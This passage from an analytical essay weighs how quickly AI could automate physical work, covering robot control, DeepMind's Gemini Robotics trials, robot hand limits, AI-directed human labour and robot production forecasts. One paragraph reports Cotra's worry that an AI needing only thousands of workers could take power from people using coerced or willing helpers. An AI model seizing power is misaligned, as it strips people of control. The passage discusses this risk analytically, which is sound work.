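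Engineers often divide a robot's control into layers. Asséo describes the layers that Figure, a Californian start-up, has published for its Helix 02 system. The lowest keeps the robot balanced, the middle one turns what the robot sees into actions such as grasping, and the top one reasons and plans when the situation is unfamiliar. Balance has improved fastest. Figure says it replaced 109,504 lines of handwritten code for that layer with a single learned model of 10 million parameters, which is tiny compared with a chatbot. At Beijing's humanoid games in August 2026, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds; the winning time a year earlier was 21.5 seconds. The robot was almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record, but it could not stop and crashed into the padded barrier.

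A language model's skills should carry over most easily to the top layer, because the model can already work out the steps of a job. The middle layer is harder to teach, and engineers combine several methods to do it.

Engineers usually begin with demonstrations. A person operates the robot remotely (teleoperation) while a computer records the camera images and joint movements. Engineers then train a model to produce the same movements when it receives similar images. Each hour of demonstration occupies a person and a robot for an hour.

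According to Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*, Google DeepMind trained its July 2026 model on every task in the launch video, using teleoperation, video examples and simulation. Google DeepMind claims on its product page, *Gemini Robotics*, that the model can also complete tasks it wasn't trained on. Both statements may be true, but if Engadget is right, the video is not evidence that the model can do untrained tasks.

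A more capable AI might need far fewer demonstrations. The short gap in Cotra's Planned Obsolescence forecast relies on this, and there is some early evidence for it. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that a smaller version of the model that runs on the robot itself can adapt to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. This works even when the new robot's shape, sensors and joints are very different. But the model is transferring movements it learned on other robots, which is easier than learning an unfamiliar trade from 200 examples.

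Simulation replaces some of the real practice. Engineers build a virtual copy of a scene, where a simulated robot can attempt a task thousands of times without breaking anything. Building such copies used to take a lot of skilled programming, so better software helps directly here. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) describes how Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon generated thousands of simulated trials for Gemini Robotics 2.5, the successor released in November 2026, from scenes recorded with real cameras. Engineers combined these trials with real demonstrations.

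A simulated bolt has only the friction that somebody gave it. If nobody has measured how a corroded thread behaves just before it gives way, a robot can practise in the simulation for years and still learn to turn the bolt with the wrong force. A better AI could probably infer the missing physics from fewer tests, but a person or a robot would still have to test some real bolts.

Reinforcement learning lets a robot improve on what its demonstrators did. The robot tries a task and receives a score, and training makes the movements that led to high scores more likely. Someone has to produce those scores. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) lists this kind of work among the model's uses, including labelling recordings afterwards and estimating how far a robot has got with its task. This could save people many hours of watching robots.

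It would not make the attempts much shorter. Suppose a robot takes two hours to change a pump. A hundred robots working day and night would make 1,200 attempts a day, assuming each one has a fresh pump waiting and nothing breaks. A large computer cluster might make the same number of attempts at a programming task in minutes. An AI that chose its experiments well might need fewer attempts, and an owner with more money could buy more robots.

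Robots already at work provide more data, because they run into failures that no engineer thought to simulate. AI can help sort through these failures, and DeepMind already uses Argon to work out from video why a task failed. Getting started is difficult because customers will not buy many robots until the robots are useful, which may require data from many customers. *AI 2027* avoids this problem by assuming that several companies have large robot fleets by 2027.

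A more capable AI would reduce the number of real-world trials at every one of these steps, but it would not obviously eliminate them at any step. The forecasts with short gaps can be right only if the reduction is very large.

### A general-purpose model at the controls

Argon also offers a more direct test of whether AI skill carries over, because it is a general model that Google did not build only for robots. In one of Rao's examples, it controls Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with an arm, and has to put drink cans in a pedal bin. Argon first builds a working copy of the bin in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and practises balancing the robot on three legs there. The real robot then steps on the pedal, checks the position of its hand and drops the can inside.

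In another example, Argon uses a simple robotic arm to set a fallen mug upright and put a crumpled napkin in it. Rao calls this zero-shot control, meaning that the model had no training on that particular task. According to the prompt, Argon receives a picture from a camera on the robot's wrist, overlaid with a grid in centimetres and marks showing where the gripper will close. It chooses from a list of ready-made commands, such as "look at", "grasp", "place" and "move until contact". A rough attempt takes two to four commands, and a careful one up to 20. After each turn, Argon receives a new picture and corrects its plan.

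So engineers had already solved much of the middle layer by writing the commands and calibrating the camera. Argon decides where to grasp and detects when the grasp has failed, while other software moves the joints. This arrangement works well for a mug and a napkin, but it would not for a seized bolt, because the important adjustments happen within a fraction of a second, between one command and the next.

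These examples are videos, so they show that the robots managed each task at least once. Argon also scored 87 per cent on ERQA, a test of reasoning about physical scenes, which Rao says is higher than any other frontier model's score. But ERQA is a question-and-answer test, so a model can do well on it without moving anything.

Using a large model to control fine movement can also cause delays. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, so its commands take time to reach the robot, as UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* notes in its summary of an Ars Technica report. A short delay does little harm while the robot is deciding which shelf to walk to, but it matters more once the hand has started to crush a cup. The smaller models that run on the robot avoid this delay but have less computing power to work with.

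### Results from 2026

Earlier Gemini Robotics models controlled only a humanoid's upper body, for tasks at a table. Parada reports that Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, controls the whole robot. One robot it controls is Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik. When someone asks Apollo 2 to put a watering can into a bin on the bottom shelf, it walks to the table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and puts the can in the bin. She concedes that the robots still need to move faster.

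Parada (2026) announced the successor in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* on 10 November, less than four months later. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette.

The table gives some success rates from DeepMind's own tests. The software vendor eesel AI collected the July model's figures in a blog article, *Gemini Robotics 2*. The figures for the November model's laboratory tasks come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) describes the factory trial.

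| Model | Task | Robot or setting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Precise insertion | Franka Duo arms with a two-fingered gripper | 89.6% |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Ziplock bag | Five-fingered hand | 40% |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Closing a toolbox lid | Laboratory | 93%, up from 0% |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table | Laboratory | 75%, up from 29% |
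| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | Laboratory | 52%, up from 0% |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Picking out metal brackets and placing them in trays | Apollo 2 at two Mercedes-Benz plants | 96% |

DeepMind summarises the improvement as a 30 to 100 per cent increase in success rate, depending on the type of task. These are relative gains, so a rise from 40 to 52 per cent would count as 30 per cent. Individual results varied far more widely. Success with the mug rose by about 160 per cent, and a relative gain can't be calculated for a rise from zero. The robots also finished tasks 20 to 30 per cent faster.

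In the laboratory, the model takes down a mug three times out of four but fails at sweeping a floor almost half the time. People's abilities are usually less uneven, and someone who can take down a mug can also sweep. These success rates are too low for a robot to work alone in a kitchen.

The Mercedes-Benz trial is the strongest result because it took place on working production lines, at Kecskemét in Hungary and Sindelfingen in Germany. Apollo 2 moved loose metal brackets from bins to trays, placing them in the order each vehicle needed. DeepMind says the robot corrected gaps by itself. Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said the models improved a lot in a few weeks of additional training and lost very little performance when they moved to the factory. If that holds for other jobs, it answers part of the worry about friction, since robots that do well in the laboratory have often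 done badly outside it.

DeepMind calls the trial a pilot, and the 96 per cent success rate is the company's own figure. Infobae doesn't give the number of attempts, so the precision of that figure is unknown. With 48 successes in 50 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 87 to 99 per cent, while with 4,800 in 5,000 the range would be only about one percentage point wide. It is also unclear what counts as a success. If the rate is for single brackets, a tray holds ten and the errors are independent, only about two trays in three would be entirely right before any corrections.

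Even at face value, 96 per cent is low for a factory. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99 per cent of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. At 96 per cent, it would make 400. UA.News reports that Rao, a robotics director at DeepMind, expects the last 4 per cent to be difficult. Parada, who heads the robotics group, said developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do a broad range of tasks.

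That choice matters because the staged forecasts generally assume robots that are both general and reliable. The 96 per cent figure comes from extra training on one job in two factories, and results across the wider range of tasks are lower. So far, the robots are closest to practical use when they are most specialised, like the machines that came before them.

### Brains or bodies

Cotra attributes the limited use of today's humanoids mainly to their "brains", whereas Lee attributes much of it to their bodies. If Lee is right, even a brilliant AI would have to wait for better hardware.

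Cotra's favourite comparison is with driverless cars, which she thinks were also held back mainly by cognition. Lee agrees that the problem with cars was mostly software. But the comparison may favour her side too much. People had been driving cars for a century, so nobody doubted that a car's body was good enough for driving. She and Lee disagree about whether a robot's hand is good enough for plumbing.

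Lee's case rests largely on the human hand, which has many touch sensors, moves very precisely and can turn in many directions. He understands that dancing, though impressive to watch, is fairly easy for robots because it is mostly a matter of physics. Picking something up without crushing it is much harder, because the hand has to apply just the right force. He also thinks the body may have advantages that steel and plastic cannot easily match, such as the ability to heal a cut finger. Engineers can build aeroplanes that outdo birds in some respects, he said, but they are nowhere near building a bird that can land on a branch with a real bird's energy efficiency. Lee considers the cost and durability of robots at least as big a problem as their dexterity.

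The roboticist Rodney Brooks has made a related argument about touch. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, summarised it as saying that robots lack the sensors to record the signals on which human dexterity depends. If so, the shortage of data is worse than Forethought's argument implies. A company could pay for a million hours of demonstrations and still not capture what the engineer feels as the bolt begins to turn, and a more capable model could not learn from information that nobody had recorded.

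Collier also gave the usual reply, that a robot doesn't need human senses if it has others. A camera can't do everything an eye can, but driverless cars make up for this with lidar and radar, which measure distance with laser light and radio waves. A robot hand might likewise combine a pressure sensor with infrared. Engineers have at least begun to collect touch data on a large scale. Infobae reports that DeepMind used a Chinese dataset with 5,000 hours of manipulation to give different robots a shared sense of touch, so that one could use what another had learned. This weakens the claim that useful touch data cannot exist, though the sensors may still not record enough for the most delicate work.

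Another reply is to change the objects instead of the hands. Lee himself suggested that if robots were cheap and reliable but had clumsy hands, people might put bigger knobs on machines so that the robots could still do most tasks. This would work best in new factories. A company building a chemical plant for robots could choose pumps with large quick-release fittings, but an existing plant has hundreds of old pumps, and replacing them might cost more than continuing to pay the engineer. Clumsy hands might therefore delay a new robot-run industry much less than they delay the automation of ordinary trades.

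DeepMind's results give some support to Cotra. The July and November models both ran on Apollo 2 with the same five-fingered hand, and on the Franka Duo with two-fingered grippers. Much of the improvement in less than four months therefore probably came from software and training, and the robots could evidently do more than the earlier software allowed. In the company's own tests, a new method that checks the robot's reasoning while it acts also raised the rate of safe task completion by 33 per cent near obstacles and by 43 per cent near people.

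How much more they have is unclear. In July Parada still described human-level dexterity as something to work towards, and DeepMind admitted, in a chart caption that eesel AI quotes, that multi-finger manipulation "remains challenging". By November the product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, was advertising "human-level dexterity", which looks like marketing. Eight days after the launch, Rachman and colleagues wrote that mechanical hands are far less dexterous than the hands evolution produced. One of them, Demetra Brady, is listed among the people who developed Gemini Robotics 2, so this view was not confined to outsiders.

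The July results also show that simple grippers did better than five-fingered hands on almost every task. The hands may lack the sensors for fine work, as Lee and Brooks would expect, or the software may not yet be able to coordinate so many joints, as Cotra would. The comparison is also between different tasks, such as inserting a part and closing a bag.

A better test would put a person in control of the robot. Suppose the pump engineer operates a humanoid from another room, using only its cameras, sensors and hands. If she can change the pump in a reasonable time, the body is good enough for that job, and any failure by an AI using the same body is the AI's fault. Training by teleoperation already gives limited evidence of this kind, since every successful demonstration shows that the body can do the task at least once. Engadget mentions that human operators controlled Tesla's Optimus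 robots in a high-profile demonstration. This embarrassed the company but, if anything, suggests that the robots' bodies were capable of the tasks shown.

If the engineer fails, the result is harder to interpret, because the remote controls may be at fault. The picture may arrive late, or she may be unable to feel what the robot's fingers touch. Testing with better controls would help show whether they were the problem. Cotra would also like to know whether engineers could build a great hand for $100 million. If they could, the main obstacle to better hands would be cost, which tends to fall as production grows. If they couldn't, Lee's case would be much stronger.

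Researchers could measure how much of the problem lies in the robot and how much in the AI by testing the same job in three ways: an engineer does it by hand, the engineer does it by remotely controlling a robot, and an AI does it with the same robot. In an invented example, the engineer succeeds 99 per cent of the time by hand and 80 per cent through the robot, while the AI succeeds 40 per cent of the time. The robot's body and remote controls would account for the 19 points between the engineer's two results, and the AI for the 40 points by which it trails her when both use the robot. Better AI could then fix most of the problem without new hardware. If the engineer succeeded only 45 per cent of the time through the robot, most of the problem would lie in the body or the controls, and a more intelligent AI would first have to help design, build and test a better hand.

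## People directed by AI as an intermediate stage

If robot hands stay too clumsy for jobs like changing a pump, AI could direct people to do them in the meantime. Suppose a former accountant goes into a cramped pump bay with an earpiece and a camera on his helmet. The AI recognises the model of pump, tells him which valves to close, and reads the pressure gauge through the camera before telling him to loosen anything. He doesn't need to know why the steps come in that order. He supplies the balance, the sense of touch and the ability to change his grip when a bolt starts to slip.

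AI-directed labour doesn't have to wait for better robots, because factories already make huge numbers of the phones and headsets that AI could use to instruct people. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a later podcast conversation, Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill still put it at the start of the physical stage. Delivery apps already do a mild version of this when they tell drivers where to go next.

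Besides instructing individuals, AI could use recordings from every worker to look for better ways to run a whole factory or industry. It could also coordinate large projects by following everybody's actions and changing the plan as they go. If the accountant finds a cracked flange, for example, the AI could order a new one, send the scaffolders to another job and warn the control room of a late restart within seconds. The recordings might also ease the shortage of data for training robots, although a camera would not record how much force a worker used.

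### The tenfold estimate

Forethought estimates that AI directing human workers could raise physical output about tenfold before reaching the limits of what people can do. It calculates this figure by multiplying three gains.

The first is better individual work, for which Forethought allows a factor of 2. In a study of mostly manual jobs, the standard deviation of workers' output (a measure of how widely they differ) was about 20 per cent of the average. If output follows a bell curve, a worker three standard deviations above the average, roughly the best of 740, produces 1.6 times as much as the average worker. A similar study implies a factor of 1.9. Forethought rounds up to 2, partly because AI might take people beyond the best of today's workers.

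Better-run firms contribute a factor of 3. Three papers on differences between firms imply that an improvement of two standard deviations would multiply a firm's productivity by 1.7 to 3.7. Forethought uses two standard deviations here instead of three because AI could quickly improve a firm's planning but, without advanced robots, could improve its equipment much less.

The last factor, another 2, comes from people who move into manual work after AI takes over their desk jobs. The factors multiply to 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10. This is a one-time gain, so the growth rate depends on how long the gain takes. Spread over ten years, a tenfold rise would mean growth of about 26 per cent a year.

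### What instruction can transfer

Forethought also cites the range of labourers' pay in the United States, $13 to $26 an hour, as evidence that workers differ in productivity. The best-paid labourers earn twice as much as the worst-paid, but only about a third more than average if the average is near the middle of the range. Pay also depends on location, since employers in expensive cities have to offer more for the same work. Differences between countries are larger, but they partly reflect equipment. A labourer with an excavator moves far more earth than one with a shovel, and advice from an AI can't make up for the lack of an excavator.

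Studies of workers within one firm are better evidence because they usually share a site and its equipment, but some of the gap must still come from strength, stamina and motivation. AI can tell an average fitter which bolt to loosen first but can't give him a stronger grip. Selection matters too, since many of the fastest fitters presumably stayed in the trade because they were good at it. Raising everyone to the level of the best worker in 740 is a very optimistic target for instruction alone. An improvement of one standard deviation would make a worker only about 1.2 or 1.3 times as productive.

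Firms also differ in ways that better management can't remove, such as having newer machines or a site beside a port. AI would also have to become much better at management than it is now. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that automation will lead to enormous growth, yet it compares Claude running a small store to a child running a lemonade stand. Forethought's estimate assumes a much more capable AI, so Claude's current weakness casts more doubt on an early start than on the eventual gain.

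If 40 per cent of workers do manual jobs and another 15 per cent join them from offices, the manual workforce grows by a factor of about 1.4. Doubling it would take 40 per cent rather than 15. The 15 per cent is the midpoint of Karpathy's guess for pure knowledge work, though he was guessing its share of the economy, not of workers. People in mixed jobs could add more. If the pump engineer spends half her day at a desk and AI takes over that half, she could do twice as much manual work without changing employer, provided the plant has enough pumps that need changing.

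Former office workers might have good reason to move into physical work. Binder expects prices for physical goods to rise at the start of an industrial boom, and thinks more people could plausibly take factory jobs while the boom lasts. Forethought is less sure that wages would rise, because a large influx of workers could hold them down. Pay might also become more equal, since workers following the same AI's instructions are easier to swap for one another.

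### Whether the gains multiply

Multiplying the first two factors probably counts some gains twice. The best firms are productive partly because they hire and train better workers, and AI would improve how a firm is run partly by guiding each worker well.

A larger problem is that people need machines, space and materials to work with. *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers the extreme case in which labour is free, and points out that growth then depends on how fast the existing factories, machines and infrastructure can produce more of themselves. A standard economic formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters:

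Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

Y is output, K is the stock of machines and buildings, L is the amount of effective labour, and A is how well firms combine them. The exponents are conventional assumptions. With these exponents, doubling labour alone raises output by about half. In Forethought's estimate, L rises fourfold (twice as many people, each twice as good) and A rises threefold. If K stays the same, output rises by a factor of 3 × 4^0.6, or about 6.9, instead of 12.

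The table compares Forethought's figures with a more cautious set.

| Gain | Forethought | Cautious version | Assumption behind the cautious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better individual work | 2 | 1.2 | AI raises workers by one standard deviation |
| Better-run firms | 3 | 1.7 | Lowest figure from the studies of firms |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.4 | 15% of the workforce joins the 40% already there |
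| Product | 12 | 2.9 | All the gains multiply |
| Product with no new machines | 6.9 | 2.3 | Labour has an exponent of 0.6 |

Doubling or tripling physical output within a few years would still be extraordinary, though it is a long way from ten.

Machines might limit output less than the formula implies. A workshop that runs one shift a day could employ three times as many people on the same machines by running three shifts, and Binder expects idle and underused factories to increase production in a boom. But a chemical plant that already runs day and night can't add shifts, and he warns that the machine tools needed to make more equipment are in short supply.

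Most raw materials look like a smaller problem. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so Binder expects that even large increases in its costs would do little to slow growth. He makes an exception for oil, because cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. In the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one participant claims that an economy ten times as large is impossible on any assumption about oil. A reply suggests making oil from coal or natural gas, which companies already do commercially, though on far too small a scale.

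Economic history gives another reason for caution. The economists Jones and Tonetti calculate that if the set of automated tasks had not changed since 1950, productivity growth in the private business sector would have been 87 per cent lower between then and 2023. Most growth came from handing more tasks to machines that were improving fast, while people hardly became more productive at the tasks they kept. AI-directed labour leaves the physical tasks with people, so it relies on them getting better at those tasks, which has contributed least to past growth. But workers in that period did not have an expert guiding them as they worked, and AI would also take over the planning.

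### A trial of AI guidance

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether chatbots help beginners with unfamiliar hands-on work. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a working biology laboratory in summer 2025. The tasks included measuring tiny volumes of liquid and keeping cells alive in a dish. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading chatbots as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and participants had to work out which materials to use.

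Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence, which four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed. So few people finished that the result is weak evidence on whether AI helps. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that about 40 per cent would succeed with AI and 19 per cent without it. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

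The AI group made more partial progress. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group. In the cell task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that success at a typical task of this kind was about 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have more than doubled the success rate, or somewhat reduced it.

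The chatbots gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often recommended the wrong materials in another task. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. An expert might have caught these mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach some skills better than text does, such as judging the health of cells by eye. If so, an earpiece would have the same weakness as text, and glasses that show the worker what to do might work better.

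Unlike workers directed by an AI, the trial's participants decided when to ask for help. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, so the chatbots could not see what those people were doing. An AI that watched all the time could interrupt before a mistake ruined a week's work. AI models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025. The trial therefore probably understates what AI direction could do now, but its results cannot be used to estimate by how much.

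The study's results are more relevant to Forethought's third factor than to the first, because most participants were undergraduates who, like the accountant in the pump bay, were new to the work. A test of the first factor would give experienced fitters cameras and earpieces and measure how much more they got done.

### How many people an AI economy would need

Even after robots become common, an AI-run economy might depend on people for the remaining jobs. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people. She and Lee disagree about how far that number could fall while people still do some of the work. Cotra thinks thousands might be enough if they worked beside millions of robots and did only the remaining tasks, like the person in a nearly automatic factory who picks things up and puts them down.

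Lee expects the number to be far higher, because the work left for people is spread across the world. He mentions mining, logging, replacing fibre-optic cables on telephone poles and working in crawl spaces. Even if a robot did 99 per cent of a job at a mine in Chile, somebody would have to be there to do the rest. He does not know whether the total would be millions or hundreds of millions.

Some invented numbers show why it would be hard to reduce the human workforce to thousands. If the work takes 30 million people today and machines do 99 per cent of it, 300,000 people remain. To get down to 3,000, machines would have to do 99.99 per cent, which is two more of Karpathy's nines. Distance between sites makes this harder. Suppose 50,000 sites each need ten minutes of human work a day. That adds up to only about 1,000 full-time jobs, but if the sites are far apart, it could take 50,000 people.

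AI direction would help reduce the number of workers needed at each site. One person taking instructions through an earpiece could do the odd jobs that now take an electrician, a plumber and a fitter, so a remote mine might keep one general helper instead of three specialists. Companies could also redesign sites so that urgent repairs are rare and a travelling crew can handle the rest.

The economy could grow even if it still needed many people. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because those freed from the other 19 could move to the remaining one. This assumes that they can do that task and are willing to go where it is, so in practice the limit would come sooner. Still, AI could depend on hundreds of millions of people for decades, as Lee expects, while production grows enormously, as Binder expects.

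Cotra cares about how many people AI still needs mainly because of the risk that AI could take power from people. An AI that needs tens of millions of workers depends on much of society, but if it needed only a few thousand, it could rely on people it had coerced or who had chosen to help it. She would like somebody to map every step of AI production and track how many people are still needed.

### Tacit knowledge

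AI can direct people only if it knows what to tell them. Lee doubts that it would know enough, because much practical skill is tacit knowledge, which people have never written down. He asks Cotra to imagine that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the chip plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine.

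Cotra gives two replies. One is that companies will already have trained AI on this work through reinforcement learning, because automating it is profitable. The other is that AI may become so good at learning that it doesn't need that training. It would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

The profit motive is strong in chipmaking. Cotra says that AI companies already strain the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes their chips, and she expects demand to outgrow its expansion. Lee agrees that more plants would be profitable but questions how much automation would add. He suspects that machines already do most of the routine work in a plant and people fix what goes wrong. Unusual faults are also harder to train AI on because each one is rare. Collier, the interviewer, points out that the incentive may be even weaker for many suppliers further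 up the chain. For those suppliers, Cotra relies on general-purpose robotics, which makes her argument depend more on her second reply.

The laboratory trial slightly supports that reply. Hong and colleagues expected the cell task to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without one. But hardly anyone completed the core sequence, and trial and error would cost much more in a chip plant, where a mistake can ruin expensive wafers.

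AI-directed labour could preserve some of this knowledge. If the Taiwanese technicians wore cameras and explained each adjustment as they made it, AI could learn from them while they were still at work. They might well refuse, since the recordings would make them easier to replace.

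## How fast factories could produce robots

Once AI-directed labour reaches its limit, further growth in physical work has to come from machines. Even if software allowed a humanoid to change a pump at the chemical plant as well as the engineer can, somebody would still have to build the robots. Factories made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025.

Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how many robots the world could make if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Their report for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, is titled *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* They assume that demand is nearly unlimited, money is no obstacle, and ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run everything. They leave out robots that help to build robots and superintelligent AI that manages the expansion, both of which might speed up production.

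### Production in 2025

The table gives Denain and Rivière's estimates of how many robots factories made in 2025, and how quickly yearly production was doubling.

| Type of robot | Production in 2025 | Doubling time (2022–2025 trend) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | 98 months (about 8 years) |
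| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 42 months |
| Drones | About 16 million | 33 months |

These doubling times are for the yearly output of one type of robot, while Forethought's robot doubling time is for the whole stock of machines that do physical work. Humanoids still make up very little of that stock.

If the trend in humanoid production continued, factories would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière distrust that number for two reasons. Growing from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than growing from 500,000 to a million. Also, most buyers want today's humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots can't do much useful work, so current demand is a poor guide to what employers would buy. Denain and Rivière still give the trend some weight, because nobody has yet invested much in automated production lines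 for humanoids, and production has room to grow once demand justifies the expense.

They consider the quadruped trend more reliable because customers already use these robots for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese manufacturers have undercut Boston Dynamics by more than 90 per cent, and the cheapest models cost about $1,600. Robotic arms are a mature product. Deloitte estimates that sales of new industrial robots have been roughly 500,000 a year since 2021, with almost no growth, but thinks they could reach a million by 2030.

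### Humanoid shipments in 2026

Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 humanoid robot shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Manufacturers shipped over 16,000 more in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to more than 38,000, according to IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

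Third-quarter shipments were about 45 per cent above the first half's quarterly average. The midpoints of the two periods are four and a half months apart, so at this pace shipments would double in about eight months rather than six. That may be a first sign of the slowdown that Denain and Rivière expect, but it is based on a single quarter. Counterpoint's August projection of just over 50,000 shipments for the whole year now looks low, because only another 12,000 in the fourth quarter would be enough to reach it.

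Nobody has an exact count of humanoid robot shipments. For the first half of 2026, TechNode (2026) gives about 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance cited in ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) claims that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. Some of the difference may come from how each source defines a humanoid, such as whether it includes robots with a torso and two arms on a wheeled base. Estimates for 2025 are closer together, ranging from the research firm Omdia's count of over 13,000 (reported by Fortune, 2026) to the 16,000 installations in Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*.

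Most of these robots still don't do the work that the staged forecasts are about. By Counterpoint Research's count, more than 60 per cent of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research or producing training data. About 19 per cent went to service jobs such as guiding visitors. Manufacturing took 13 per cent and warehousing 5 per cent, together about 4,000 robots. IT Home reports that most of the growth in the third quarter came from theme parks, shops and other public places, while factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage. MERICS, a research institute that studies China, reports that humanoids in Chinese factories are half as efficient as people.

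Counterpoint Research expected logistics, manufacturing and the car industry to account for 72 per cent of humanoid installations in 2027. That would require a very abrupt change in who buys them.

Market analysts generally expect growth to slow considerably by 2030. IDC (2026) forecasts shipments of over 510,000 humanoids that year, and TechNode gives a figure of 500,000. Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 from the Chinese market, according to an article on the Shanghai Stock Exchange's website (2026). If shipments grew from 50,000 in 2026 to 500,000 in 2030, they would double every 14 or 15 months. These look like forecasts of ordinary commercial growth, without the sudden leap in ability that Denain and Rivière imagine. They may be too cautious. In June, Fortune reported that Morgan Stanley expected Chinese sales of around 28,000 for 2026. Counterpoint's worldwide count, which is mostly Chinese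 robots, passed that number during the third quarter, though the bank's forecasts count only sales to outside customers.

### Growth after past demand shocks

Denain and Rivière use two methods to estimate how much a leap in ability would speed up production. In the first, they look at cases where a sudden need forced manufacturers to make far more of a complicated product. In the table, a growth factor of 2.8 means factories made 2.8 times as many planes each year as the year before. The last column shows the growth factor after the shock divided by the growth factor before it.

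| Case | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
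| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière take 1.4 to 2.2 as the acceleration in the most comparable cases, excluding rubber, which was higher, and drones, which were lower. They apply this range to robots. Quadruped production doubles every ten months, so it grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year. Multiplying this by 1.4 to 2.2 gives a factor of 3.2 to 5.1, which means doubling every five to seven months (they say five to eight). For drones, wheeled robots and arms, they estimate a doubling time of 10 to 16 months.

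For humanoids, they suppose that growth slows to a doubling every nine months by the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 a year and the demand shock arrives. Shipments in 2026 are roughly on this path. The third quarter's 16,000 is equivalent to 64,000 a year, which would grow to about 230,000 a year by the end of 2027 if it doubled every nine months. With the historical acceleration, production would reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

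The top of that range looks too high. Doubling every nine months means growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, and multiplying that by 2.2 gives 5.5, which is faster than any case in the table. Even at synthetic rubber's pace of 4.65 times a year, production would reach only about 20 million after three years. A shock might push growth towards some practical limit instead of multiplying the earlier growth rate, in which case an industry already growing fast would gain less from it.

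History is also an uncertain guide because the circumstances differ. Wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks, which no robot company can do. Even with that power and plenty of money, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. But the reward for making robots that can do most manual jobs could be far larger than for any product in the table, which would give companies a stronger reason to remove obstacles. Factories also aren't always necessary, since Ukraine's production of small drones began in workshops and rose to over two million a year.

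### Building the factories

Denain and Rivière's second method starts from what a manufacturer would need, first of all a factory. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China would take about six to nine months if money were not a constraint, though Chinese factories usually take 10 to 12. Equivalent projects in most Western countries take two years or more. Putting up the building is the smaller part of the job, because the company also has to install and test precise equipment, work out the production process and train the staff.

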